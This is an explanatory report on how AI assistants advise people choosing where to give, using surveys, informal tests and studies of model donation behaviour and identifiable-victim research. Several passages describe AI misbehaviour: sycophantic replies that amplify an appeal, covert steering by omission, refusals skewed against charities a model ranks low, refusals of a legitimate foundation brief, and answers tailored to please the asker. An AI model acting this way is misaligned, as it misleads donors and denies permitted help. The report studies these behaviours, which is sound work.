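# How AI assistants should advise users deciding where to give to charity

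## The donor's question and the three ways to answer it

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice about charity. A user may want to know which charity to support, whether a fundraiser is genuine, or how much a gift would accomplish. Friends, clergy, newspapers and charity evaluators (organisations that rate or recommend charities) have long answered such questions. An assistant is unusual among these advisers because it can respond to one person's exact circumstances, often minutes before they donate, while the same model talks with millions of others. A small habit in its answers can therefore redirect a good deal of money. People disagree about how assistants should advise donors, partly because many donors already feel strongly about one appeal, and partly because one gift can achieve far more than another of the same size.

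The example used throughout is a user who has $500 to give away. She has just seen a crowdfunding page for a child's medical treatment, with a photograph, a few paragraphs from a parent, and a bar showing how much money is still needed. She pastes the page into an assistant and asks whether to give there.

Her situation is fairly ordinary. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, an American charity evaluator, surveyed more than 1,500 US adults in December 2025 for its *2026 Donor Trust Report* (2026). Of these, 8% had given through a crowdfunding site that year and 12% had responded to an appeal on social media. When the Alliance asked for the three most effective ways to make a difference, 31% included giving directly to an individual in need and 45% included giving money to a charity. So a good many donors think giving through a page like this one is an effective way to help.

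### What people ask

The requests that reach an assistant differ mainly in how much the user has already decided.

| Request | Example | What the user has settled |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | "Where should I give $500?" | That she wants to give |
| A cause already chosen | "Who is helping after the wildfires?" | The cause |
| A named charity to check | "Is this hospital charity any good?" | A candidate, provisionally |
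| An appeal that has just moved the user | "Should I give to this child's page?" | A strong inclination |
| A religious obligation | "Where can I pay my zakat?" | The duty, and often the amount and who may receive it |
| An instruction to make the gift | "Send $500 to the food bank." | Everything |

Open questions often come from people with little experience of giving. Dunckelman and Pfeifer (2026), in *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, imagine a woman who reads that more children are dying from preventable causes and wants to help, but does not know where to turn. A few years ago, they write, she might have typed "Where should I donate to save children's lives?" into a search engine and spent an hour comparing ratings and annual reports. Like the woman who asked about the crowdfunding page, she wants to help a sick child, but she has named an outcome and no recipient, so an adviser has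 far more options to suggest.

A user who has chosen a cause still has to choose an organisation. The cause may be a whole cause area, such as global health, animal welfare or the arts, or as narrow as one disaster in one county. Fundraise Up, which sells donation software to nonprofits, builds its marketing around a donor with a narrow cause, who asks an assistant how to support local efforts after wildfires.

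Users ask assistants to check a named charity because trust in charities is low. In the Alliance's survey, 67.7% of respondents called it essential to trust a charity before donating, but only 18.3% reported high trust in charities. A user who wants a verdict on one charity may be asking whether it is honest or whether it does much good, and the two questions need different evidence.

Religious giving has its own rules. Zakat, the annual almsgiving Islam requires of Muslims with enough wealth, is usually 2.5% of qualifying assets, and the Qur'an names eight categories of recipient. If an assistant answers a question about zakat with a general list of excellent charities, the user may donate to one and still not fulfill her obligation, even if the money does a lot of good.

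The newest kind of request is an instruction to make the gift. In Fundraise Up's description, the donor picks the organisation and confirms the payment, and the assistant routes her to the charity's checkout. The company's announcement describes this happening in a single chat, where the donor asks what she can do, the assistant names a few nonprofits, and she picks one without opening a website. An open question can therefore become an instruction within a minute or two, and the assistant's shortlist largely determines where she gives.

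### Amplifying, deferring and informing

Amplifying means strengthening the appeal the user has already seen. An amplifying assistant might tell the user with $500: "What a brave little girl, and what a difference your $500 would make to her family right now. With treatment so close, I'd give today if you can." This reply gives the user no new facts. It repeats the page's points about the child and the deadline and adds the assistant's endorsement. A model can do this even if no one has instructed it to raise money. Language models are known to tend toward sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and someone who has just read a moving page fairly obviously wants to hear yes.

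Deferring means that the assistant helps the user carry out her stated preference without adding considerations of its own. A deferring reply might be: "If you want to help this child, giving through the page will do that, provided the organiser really is collecting for the family. I can go through the page with you to check who receives the money, and then show you how to give." Offering to check still counts as deferring, because a user who wants to help this child also wants the money to reach the child. The assistant doesn't mention other children or other charities, because the user did not ask about them.

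Informing means openly adding facts about what different donations achieve and leaving the choice to the user. For example, the assistant might say, "Your $500 would go towards this child's treatment, though it's worth first checking that the organiser is collecting for the family. If you want to help sick children more widely, the same sum would let the Against Malaria Foundation provide bed nets for more than a hundred people. The choice is yours." The user can weigh or ignore this comparison, which nobody raising money for one child has a reason to offer.

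All three differ from steering, which is pushing a user towards a particular choice, openly or covertly, though the difference can be small. An amplifying reply becomes steering if the assistant urges her to give today. An informing reply becomes steering if the assistant repeats the comparison after she has declined it, makes the crowdfunding page sound worse than it is, or drops the page from the options without saying so. The facts in a steering reply may all be accurate, so a listener would have to look at emphasis, repetition and omission to notice the steering.

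How much the policies differ depends on the request. If a donor tells the assistant to send $500 to the food bank, a deferring assistant sends it once she confirms, while an informing one has to decide whether to interrupt. Much of the argument between the two policies is about that decision. An open question gives a deferring assistant little to defer to, because the donor has stated no preference beyond wanting to do some good. Any charity the assistant names therefore reflects a judgement she did not supply. It can ask her what she cares about first, and often should, but "children" or "my city" still leaves hundreds of organisations. Naming the three most famous charities is as much a choice on her behalf as naming the three with the strongest evidence.

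### Evaluators and model specifications

An assistant that wants outside evidence about a charity will usually find it with an evaluator, and evaluators do two rather different jobs.

Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance mostly examine whether a charity is sound as an organisation. Charity Navigator gives American charities up to four stars, based heavily on their finances and accountability, though it now also scores some of them on impact. The Alliance applies 20 standards covering governance, finances, fundraising practices and the reporting of results, and publishes its findings for free. Evaluators like these can cover many organisations because much of the information they need is in tax filings and other documents that charities already produce.

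GiveWell studies a different question, which is how much good an extra donation does. Its researchers estimate the cost-effectiveness of a small number of programmes, mainly in global health, and recommend the few that come out best. Cost-effectiveness here means the amount of a stated good outcome per unit of money. GiveWell's recommendations are especially influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or time.

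The two kinds of verdict can easily differ. A well-governed charity with clean accounts may run a programme that achieves little per dollar, and its star rating would not show this. The absence of a GiveWell recommendation is weak evidence against a charity, since GiveWell has never studied most charities in depth. If a user asks "is this charity good?" and the assistant quotes a star rating, the user may well take it as a judgement of the charity's results, when it only covers honesty and organisation.

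Neither kind of evaluator directly helps with the $500 example. A parent raising money for a child's treatment is not a charity, so there are no charity accounts to check and no programme to study. The assistant has to work from the fundraising page and whatever it can find about the people behind it.

Evaluators also reach donors indirectly. Blue State, an agency that runs fundraising and marketing for nonprofits, tells its clients that AI search engines build their answers partly from trusted watchdogs, forums and news outlets. Blue State gives no measurement to support this, but if the agency is right, a donor who has never heard of Charity Navigator may still receive its judgement without the explanation of what the stars cover.

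An assistant's developer shapes which of the three policies it follows. A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers train their models to follow these documents, with imperfect success, and outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them. A specification also limits the instructions a model can take from operators, the businesses or charities that build products on it. Suppose a crowdfunding company puts an assistant on its site and tells it to encourage visitors to give. If our user asked her question there, she would get an amplifying assistant, and how far it could go would depend on what the model's specification lets an operator ask for.

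### How many donors ask an assistant

Few donors seem to use AI to find and research causes so far. According to *How will AI tools affect online giving?* (Uchida, 2025), 4.5% of the 1,728 donors Blue State surveyed in 2025 did so, or about 78 people. If the respondents were a random sample of donors, the margin of error would be roughly one percentage point either way. The three most common ways of discovering an organisation were word of mouth, social media and search engines.

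The agency also examined visits to 24 nonprofit websites. AI tools accounted for 2% of the traffic between January and October 2025, an increase of about 1,000% on the year before, which implies an earlier share of around 0.2%. Blue State sells nonprofits help with adapting to AI search, so it has an incentive to emphasize the growth rate. Growth from such a small base is weak evidence of where the share will settle.

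Visits are a poor measure of how many people ask assistants for advice, because someone who gets a full answer may never click through. Visits from search engines to the same sites fell by 35% over the period. The consultancy M+R found a similar month-by-month decline through 2025 in its 2026 benchmarks study of 180 nonprofits. It attributes the drop to chatbots and to searches that end on Google's results page, where an AI summary has already answered the question. Ordinary search still brought in 39% of all visits in its sample.

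Visitors who arrived from an AI tool stayed more than 70% longer than other visitors but donated at about one-eighth of the average rate. M+R found that 1.6% of visitors to its participants' sites made a gift. An eighth of that rate would be one donor in every 500 visitors, though this estimate is rough because the samples differ. Donors who came from AI tools gave $250 on average, close to the $254 average for donors who came through a search engine. With 2% of the visits and an eighth of the usual donation rate, AI tools would account for about one online gift in 400, so the $250 average is presumably based on few donations.

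Chris Maddocks of Blue State, whom Uchida interviewed, thinks people use AI for research but do not yet turn to it when they are ready to pay. The long visits fit that explanation. The low donation rate may also understate how much giving involves an assistant at some point, because a donor who reads an assistant's answer on Monday and types the charity's address into her browser on Friday would be counted as a direct visitor.

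In the Alliance's survey, 59% of respondents said they usually ask questions or look for information before giving, and 7% of that group named AI summaries among the sources that influence them most. That is about 4% of everyone surveyed, close to Blue State's figure, although the question was different. Charities' own websites (54%) and third-party monitoring organisations (39%) were far more common answers. Respondents aged 18 to 20 named AI summaries most often (12%), and none aged about 80 and over did, though age groups this narrow contain few people. The Alliance had not offered AI summaries as an answer before, so it has no trend to report.

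Both surveys date from 2025, and there are signs that the numbers have changed since. Chappell and Koshy (2026), in *Donor Perceptions of AI*, surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026 and found that 49.7% called themselves very familiar with AI, up from 31.6% two years earlier. Their questions were about charities' use of AI, however, and donors who are familiar with AI may not ask it where to give. Google search now opens an AI interface by default, according to Blue State, and this change probably matters more. In the Alliance's survey, 35% of the people who look for information before giving named general web searches as an influence, five times as many as named AI summaries. Donors who search this way will now get an AI's answer without having decided to consult one.

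## What assistants tell donors today

An assistant's advice depends heavily on how the donor asks. Leading models mostly recommend global health charities when asked an open question about giving money away, and they often reason as effective altruists do. They have done much less of this when the question was about animals or Africa, or came from a worried parent. The evidence comes from two informal tests by people interested in effective giving, and from several larger studies of how models divide money among causes or people. None of these observed real donors, and developers have since released newer models.

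### Open questions about giving

*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports how seven models answered one question on 9 May 2026: "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The tester ran two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort, for ten configurations in total, and scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how openly it drew on effective altruism. An answer scored 3 if it endorsed effective altruism by name as the way to decide, 2 if it aimed to do the most good without using the name, and 1 if it favourably cited an associated framework or organisation, often GiveWell. The tester also recorded how each answer ranked certain causes, using the order of mention when the model gave no explicit ranking.

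| Configuration | Score | Global health | Animal welfare | Risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 1st | 2nd | absent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1st | absent | 2nd |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 2 | 1st | 2nd | absent |
| GPT-5.5, extended | 2 | 1st | absent | absent |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 0 | 2nd | absent | absent |
| Gemini 3, fast | 0 | 1st | absent | 3rd |
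| Gemini 3, thinking | 0 | 1st | absent | 4th |
| Gemini 3, pro | 3 | 1st | absent | joint 2nd |
| Grok 4.1, fast | 1 | 4th | absent | 3rd |

Eight of the ten answers put global health first. Five scored 2 or 3, meaning they adopted effective-altruist principles without being asked about doing the most good. Even the three answers that scored 0 put effective global health work first or second.

One person gave these scores, based on one answer per configuration, so each row is weak evidence on its own. Gemini 3 scored 0 at two settings and 3 at another, but with one answer per setting, the difference could have come from the setting or from chance. A reader who tried the question in French and Spanish found that language made little difference, but was surprised by how much the answers varied between attempts. Five days after the test, the tester added a caveat to the post that the results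 were more sensitive to the prompt than they had first seemed.

The question also asks what the model would do with imaginary money of its own, which is different from asking what the user should do. A donor has a family, a city and perhaps a religion, and any of these may properly affect where she gives. The model has no such ties, so it can easily give an impartial answer. Its default is still informative, because it might have favoured AI research or its owner's interests, as the tester pointed out in the replies. But the model had no user to defer to, so its answer reveals little about whether an assistant would defer to one.

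### When the money is the user's

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models' donation advice matches their own judgements. The researchers took 72 possible recipients, all of one type, and asked five leading models, pair by pair, which had the most positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user said she had won $1,000 in the lottery, named two of the recipients and asked which one to donate to. The researchers ranked the recipients by each set of choices and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

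Slama and colleagues call the first ranking the model's preferences. But the question was about impact, so an honest adviser who recommends whatever she believes does more good would be expected to give the same kind of ranking. Either way, what a model ranks highly is a good guide to what it will tell a user to fund when it has to pick. The paper doesn't name the models or the type of recipient, so readers can't check whether the rankings were sensible.

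The researchers had to push the models to choose. They acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, asked for only a name, and used another technique to make each reply begin with a statement of compliance. Without that technique, the models often refused. One model still hadn't given a valid answer after 100 attempts in 37% of its trials. Three of the five mostly explained that giving is a personal decision, which is a kind of deferring reply.

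However, all five models refused more often when the options ranked low in their own ordering, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A refusal can therefore look neutral, and a user who asks only once can't tell that the assistant refuses more often for charities it ranks low.

Assistants may also resist donors who have already chosen a cause. In *I Gave Frontier AI Models $1 Billion for Digital Health*, Vota (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Gemini to act as the chief investment officer of a foundation whose donor wanted the money spent fast in low- and middle-income countries. Vota reports that all three refused. This result comes from a single prompt with an extreme sum and may have little bearing on a gift of $500.

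### Ordinary wording

Several readers of *The AIs seem like EAs* tried questions closer to what a typical donor might type. One wrote as a parent who had taken their son to hospital, realised how many families have fewer options, and wanted to know if they could do anything to help. Gemini was asked this a couple of times and offered nothing resembling effective-altruist ideas. This is weak evidence, because Gemini had also scored 0 at two of its three settings on the original question, and the parent never mentioned money. But the parent's message is much closer than the original question to that of the user with the crowdfunding page, who also starts from one sick child.

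The tester then asked his mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, to put the question in her own words. She asked each model what it would do with some money to give away. ChatGPT's answer scored 1, Claude's 2 and Gemini's 0. He later attributed most of the drop to her using the free versions, and part of it to small changes in wording, such as "what would you do with it" instead of "where would you give it". Many donors use the free versions, so the May scores probably overstate how much effective altruism ordinary users see. Another reader, also without logging in, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral to distribute a million dollars, and none gave anything to animals.

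Religious questions drew more mixed advice. When a reader asked about this year's tzedakah, the giving that Jewish law requires, Claude set out the traditional order of family, the local poor, the wider Jewish community and then everyone else. It added that a donation can achieve far more in some places than in others, and suggested giving most of the money close to home while keeping a meaningful portion for high-impact global work. ChatGPT answered the same question by listing GiveWell's Top Charities Fund as one of six options and suggesting 10–20% for global giving of that kind. For sadaqah, the voluntary giving that Muslims do beyond zakat, the reply favoured underfunded emergencies such as Sudan and well-evidenced treatments such as cataract surgery. About one in six paragraphs in these answers was recognisably effective-altruist.

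When asked about zakat itself, the same reader found, Claude treated the religious rules as settling the matter and left effective altruism out. It makes sense to treat zakat differently, because its rules narrowly limit who may receive the money. Where the tradition leaves room for choice, Claude's answers come close to just informing the user. They start from her own framework, add a fact about effectiveness and propose a split that she can reject. However, the reader was in Berkeley and had given Claude standing instructions to avoid flattery and hedging. Either the location or the instructions could have made the replies more forthright.

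### Best charities, Africa and animals

An earlier test used shorter questions, more like web searches. *Answer Engine Optimisation* (2026) describes a one-hour exercise in January 2026 in which two testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions in incognito mode. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched evidence-based charity recommendations.

| What the question asked for | Mean score out of 5 |
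|---|---|
| The world's best charities | 4.3 |
| The best charities for helping others | 4.2 |
| The most impactful charities | 3.5 |
| Ways to help more people | 3.2 |
| The best African non-profits | 2.2 |
| Ways to help animals | 1.3 |

When asked about the "best charities", the models reliably named the Against Malaria Foundation and often stressed cost-effectiveness. All three also devoted at least a third of their responses to local charities and causes the user personally cared about, so even the high-scoring answers allowed for personal preferences.

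The question about Africa produced long lists of the continent's largest non-profits, probably in order of revenue. High revenue shows that an organisation is good at raising money, or that governments fund it, but is little evidence of what another $500 would do there. ChatGPT's list relied mostly on one page, and the link to it was broken. ChatGPT again took much of its answer about "most impactful charities" from a single website, whose quality the testers considered questionable. They suspected that a plain web address and clear headings had made the page easy for a model to find.

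The models' answers on animals covered responsible pet ownership, wildlife conservation and sponsoring individual animals, and hardly mentioned farms. When the testers asked why, all three gave well-sourced accounts of how many farmed animals suffer, so they evidently had the information but had not given it in response to the first question.

The testers acknowledge that they asked only one or two questions about each cause area and left out Claude because it required an account. A reader who later put the questions to Claude rated it above ChatGPT and Gemini and below Grok. The testers also call their scoring biased, since an answer earned more for mentioning effective altruism often and early and for prompting follow-up questions about it. The 1.3 for animals therefore mainly reflects a lack of effective-altruist content. Someone who wanted to volunteer at a shelter might have found the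 same answers useful, and nothing in the question indicated that the user wanted to donate.

### Appeals from individuals

The user with $500 already has a particular child in mind. Psychologists have long reported that people give more to one specific person than to an unnamed or larger group with the same need, which they call the identifiable-victim effect. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested for this effect in 16 language models, using ten experiments and almost 52,000 responses collected in March and April 2026.

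The basic experiment adapts a well-known study of human donors. The model reads that it has earned $5 and may donate any whole-dollar amount to Save the Children. Some prompts then describe a hungry child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others give figures for millions of people facing food shortages. Models donated $4.06 on average after reading about a child and $3.79 after the figures. Dividing that 27-cent gap by the typical spread of the answers gives an effect size of 0.22, which is small by the usual conventions. Raiyan compares it with the effect size of 0.10 found in a meta-analysis of human studies.

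Individual models differed very widely from that average. Kimi K2.5 favoured the child with an effect size of 1.56 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1.00, while GPT-5.2 gave more in response to the figures (−0.85). Two models donated all $5 whatever they read. The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-5.2 mildly favoured the child at a temperature of zero and strongly favoured the larger group at 0.7. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the larger group at zero and favoured neither at 0.7. Across all the models, the effect was 0.24 at a temperature of zero and 0.10 at 0.7, the setting used in most of the trials. The claim that models show twice the human effect is therefore shaky.

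The gap was much bigger in the experiment most like the crowdfunding page, in which the named child was seriously ill and her family could not afford treatment. In the version set in Appalachia, models gave $4.08 of their $5 when they read about the child, compared with $2.88 when they read only statistics about untreated children in the region. Versions set in Moldova and Mali gave similar results, with effect sizes of roughly 1.0 to 1.3. Part of the gap may be an artefact of the prompt, which invited a donation towards "the medical treatment described below" even though the statistical versions described no particular treatment.

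The number of people in need had little effect on how much the models gave. When the prompt described every child in detail, they gave $3.60 to one child and $3.59 to a group of eight. When they had to divide $5 between Rokia and a fund for the wider food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. Raiyan lists side-by-side comparison as one remedy for favoring individual stories, based on a different contrast in the data, but the nearly two-to-one split suggests that merely mentioning an alternative would not eliminate the bias.

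Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help either. The identifiable-victim effect was 0.15 with no instruction and rose to 0.41 when the prompt told models to think step by step about the situation, how many people they could help and the most effective use of the money. It vanished (−0.05) only when the prompt explicitly mentioned lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare. Models given that prompt donated more to the larger group without giving less to the child. Explaining the effect to the models backfired, because it lowered donations to the larger group and left donations to the child unchanged.

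These results are very hard to interpret as advice because in nine of the ten experiments the prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural study and should answer "as a person would". A model that favoured Rokia because it expected people to do so would be following instructions. The first experiment included a version where the model advised someone else, but the paper gives no separate result for that role. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that some assistants would amplify the effect of a moving page on donors, but it can't show how often they do.

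For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. He had 14 models rate the requests, rank them or divide $10,000 among them, without giving the models a human role to play. The cause of the need made a large difference. In one set of appeals for rent money, for example, the writer had been laid off after weak sales, had quit in the hope of better work, or had lost a job through drinking. Across all the appeals, people whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves through an ordinary choice. People who had made an ordinary choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Among those with a stigmatised cause, people who said they were trying to recover received $795 more.

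Differences by race and gender were much smaller. When appeals differed only in the writer's name, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the appeals also differed in their stories, which made the comparison less obvious, the gaps averaged $121 by race and $102 by gender. Models slightly favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but slightly disfavoured some of the same groups when they ranked appeals together.

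Lukk warns against treating the models' agreement with human ideas of who deserves help as a virtue. This agreement also matters when a donor asks an assistant to compare fundraisers. Organisers choose how to tell their stories, so the assistant may favour a family that leaves out an embarrassing detail over one that admits it. The appeals he used had no photographs, fundraising targets or record of earlier donations, so the models could react differently to a real page.

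### Why assistants answer this way

The most plausible explanation for the effective-altruist answers is the text models learn from. One reader of *The AIs seem like EAs* argued that very few people discuss where to give without a particular cause in mind, and that effective altruists wrote a large share of the text on that question. A model that repeats the most common careful answer would then sound like an effective altruist without being generally committed to the movement. This fits the January scores, which were high where GiveWell dominates the discussion and low for animals, where pet owners and wildlife groups write much more. It also fits another reader's finding that the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi gave similar answers in English.

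Models don't seem to maximise benefit in other decisions about scarce resources, which suggests they haven't learned to do so everywhere. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on medical dilemmas and found that, of four principles of medical ethics, all of them chose justice most often, ahead of the patient's benefit. They usually took justice to mean equal shares.

Experiments confirm that fairly small amounts of text can change a model's values. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model on 4,000 short stories in which a helpful character hinted at a dislike of spreadsheets only through body language. The model then chose spreadsheet tasks less often. *Small edits, large models* (2026) argues that about 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers can measurably shift how a model handles animal welfare. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained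 a very small model on animal-welfare writing and found that confident assertion and explicit moral vocabulary strengthened its pro-animal reasoning, while hedging weakened it. All three studies trained a model further or examined a narrow topic, so they establish only that the mechanism exists. Nobody has removed the effective-altruist writing from a model's training data to see whether its charity advice changes.

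Training text can't fully explain what assistants tell donors, because assistants also search the web as they answer. ChatGPT's reliance on one weak website more likely came from its search results, or from a page it had stored earlier, than from any general view of charity.

Which parts of this material an assistant gives depends on how the user words the question. The farmed-animal exchange is the clearest case, since the same models almost ignored the subject at first but explained it well after one follow-up question. The hospital message and the mother's phrasing also suggest that wording matters, although the use of free versions may partly explain the mother's case. Wording can also determine whether a model gives a definite answer. The May tester also asked about the most moral jobs, and the models gave evasive replies until he added that people disagree and told them to pick an answer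 anyway.

Personalisation based on location or saved settings looks less important. The tester had worried that the models had information placing him in the Bay Area, where effective altruism is popular, and a reader pointed out that Claude receives a user's custom instructions even in incognito mode. That reader then asked the same models and a few others the question through OpenRouter, a service that bypasses the chat apps and their saved settings, and got consistently similar answers. Models may still tailor their answers in subtler ways. Another reader reported several cases in which models seemed to identify who was prompting them and subtly adjusted their answers to please that person, though the reader could not explain how. If that is right, tests by forum regulars are an especially poor guide to the answers other people get.

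The May scores give little support to the idea that Anthropic, which has ties to effective altruism, built the movement's views into Claude. On the giving question, the three Claude configurations averaged 2.0, compared with 1.3 for GPT and 1.0 for Gemini, but on the question about jobs, Gemini scored well above both. With three answers per company, neither gap means much. Grok is the most likely case of deliberate influence by a developer, because in May its answers favored space exploration and truth-seeking, in line with the stated mission of its developer, xAI, and ranked global health only fourth. In January, though, Grok had produced more effective-altruist content than ChatGPT or Gemini.

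Developers may also shape charity advice without meaning to. Meta's LLaMA 3 70B showed an identifiable-victim effect of 0.47 in its raw form and 1.38 after the training that turns it into a helpful assistant. Raiyan suggests that people who rate answers during this training reward emotional warmth, which then influences the model's decisions about money. He acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways. The smaller LLaMA pair can't test his explanation, because its assistant version donated the full $5 every time and its raw version often failed to give a usable answer.

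## Responding to an appeal about one person

The user with $500 wants to give because she has read about one child. An assistant would help her more by asking what she wants her money to do than by warning her about the identifiable-victim effect. The evidence for the effect is much weaker than it seemed twenty years ago, and in the best-known experiment on such warnings, people who read one gave less to an individual child and no more to anyone else.

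### Identification and singularity

The identified victim effect combines the claim that people give more to a particular victim than to one nobody has picked out yet (identification) with the claim that they give more to one victim than to a group with the same need (singularity). *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often confuse the two. A crowdfunding page for one child has both features and an appeal for millions of hungry people has neither, so comparing them can't show which feature matters.

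*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether people give more when the recipient has already been picked out, even if they know nothing about that person. The study used no names or photographs, because these also show what a victim is like. In a laboratory game, 76 students each received $10, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Each player who kept the money could share it with one who had lost, identified only by a number. Players who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

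The second experiment took place around Pittsburgh, including at the airport and in shopping centres. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with families in need. The letter described four families. In one version, the charity had already decided which of them would get the next house, but the letter didn't identify the family. In the other, the charity would decide later. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and 69.5% gave something in the first group, compared with 56.9% in the second. The donations were real money, but both differences only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

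In Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), participants read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug, and some also saw names, ages and pictures. In one experiment, students in Jerusalem offered about 47% more to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one, but about a third less to eight identified children than to eight unidentified ones. Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying victims increases giving mainly when there is only one. However, each of the four conditions had 30 students or fewer, and the sums they offered varied enormously.

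Psychologists have suggested several reasons for the effect. A specific person may arouse more feeling than an abstract one. People also respond to proportions, so ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten in a country of millions. A single known child is a group of one, so helping her seems to solve the whole problem. Small and Loewenstein add that a known victim is certain to be in trouble, while a statistical victim is only at risk. Not all of these responses are mistakes, since a donor may reasonably prefer a gift whose result is fairly certain and easy to see.

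### Teaching donors about the effect

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether people would give more consistently once they understood the effect. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each for an unrelated survey, then gave each one an envelope and a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, the girl whose story Raiyan later used to test AI models. Others had statistics about hunger and displacement in four African countries. Half of the participants first read a brief lesson on how people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and whose rescue drew over $700,000 in donations.

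Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Gifts to her fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

Two further experiments produced the same pattern without telling participants about the effect. In one, with 159 people, some participants saw the statistics and Rokia's story together. In the other, 165 people first either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

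| What came before the decision | Gift after Rokia's story | Gift after statistics alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| The lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Nothing (second group of participants) | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Statistics shown with her story | $1.43 | not applicable |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint that they should give Rokia less. Small and colleagues checked this with another 99 people, all of whom read a lesson. Half read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and the other half that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and average gifts in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43.

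Small and colleagues think that analytical thought weakens the influence of sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for larger groups. Their data only weakly support this. In the first experiment, participants reported similar levels of sympathy and distress whatever they had read. Those feelings predicted donations best among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). But each group had only about 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

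### Meta-analyses and replications

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the victim receiving help. This is equivalent to the effect size of 0.10 that Raiyan used as the human benchmark for AI models. The correlation was 0.10 in studies that identified a single victim and slightly negative in studies that identified a group. The effect was most reliable for photographed children who were poor and not to blame for their poverty. The child on the crowdfunding page fits most of that description, but her family's problem is an illness, and the average effect for illness and injury was not clearly above zero.

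Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to exaggerate it. Majumder and colleagues note that the three most statistically powerful studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for missing null results. Their corrected correlation was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

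The correction is open to dispute. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can shrink a real effect twice, first through assumptions that pull the estimate towards zero and then by averaging the result with a model in which the effect is exactly zero. The corrected estimate of 0.002 therefore doesn't prove that identification never matters, but even the original 0.05 is too small to explain much about one donor.

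Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the Rokia study and found no support for the effect. Whether participants read about an identified victim explained an estimated 0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%. FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat the study. The result also casts doubt on the finding that the lesson closed the gap in donations, since the new study found no such gap.

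Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions planned in advance. Participants read about one or eight sick children whose treatment would cost $500,000, imagined that they had just earned $5, and chose how much of it to donate. On average, they offered $2.75 to a single identified child and $2.85 to a single unidentified one. For groups of eight, they offered $2.72 when the children were identified and $2.70 when they were not.

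When the description gave a nationality, participants offered more to an American child ($2.94) than to a Russian child ($2.58), and the gap was wider for groups. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that the similar sums for one child and for eight are also odd, because eight children need more help than one. Donors may pay little attention to the number of victims even if they have no special preference for a single victim.

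These replications have weaknesses. The 2006 participants held real dollar bills with a researcher nearby, while the participants in both 2024 studies were online and giving away imaginary money. That matters less for Majumder and colleagues, because the experiment they repeated was also hypothetical. But they capped donations at $5, while the original let students name any sum. About 36% of participants chose the maximum for identified American children, so some of them might have given more to one child than to another if they could. The researchers also distorted the photographs slightly to make the children harder to recognise, which may have weakened the effect of identification they were trying to measure.

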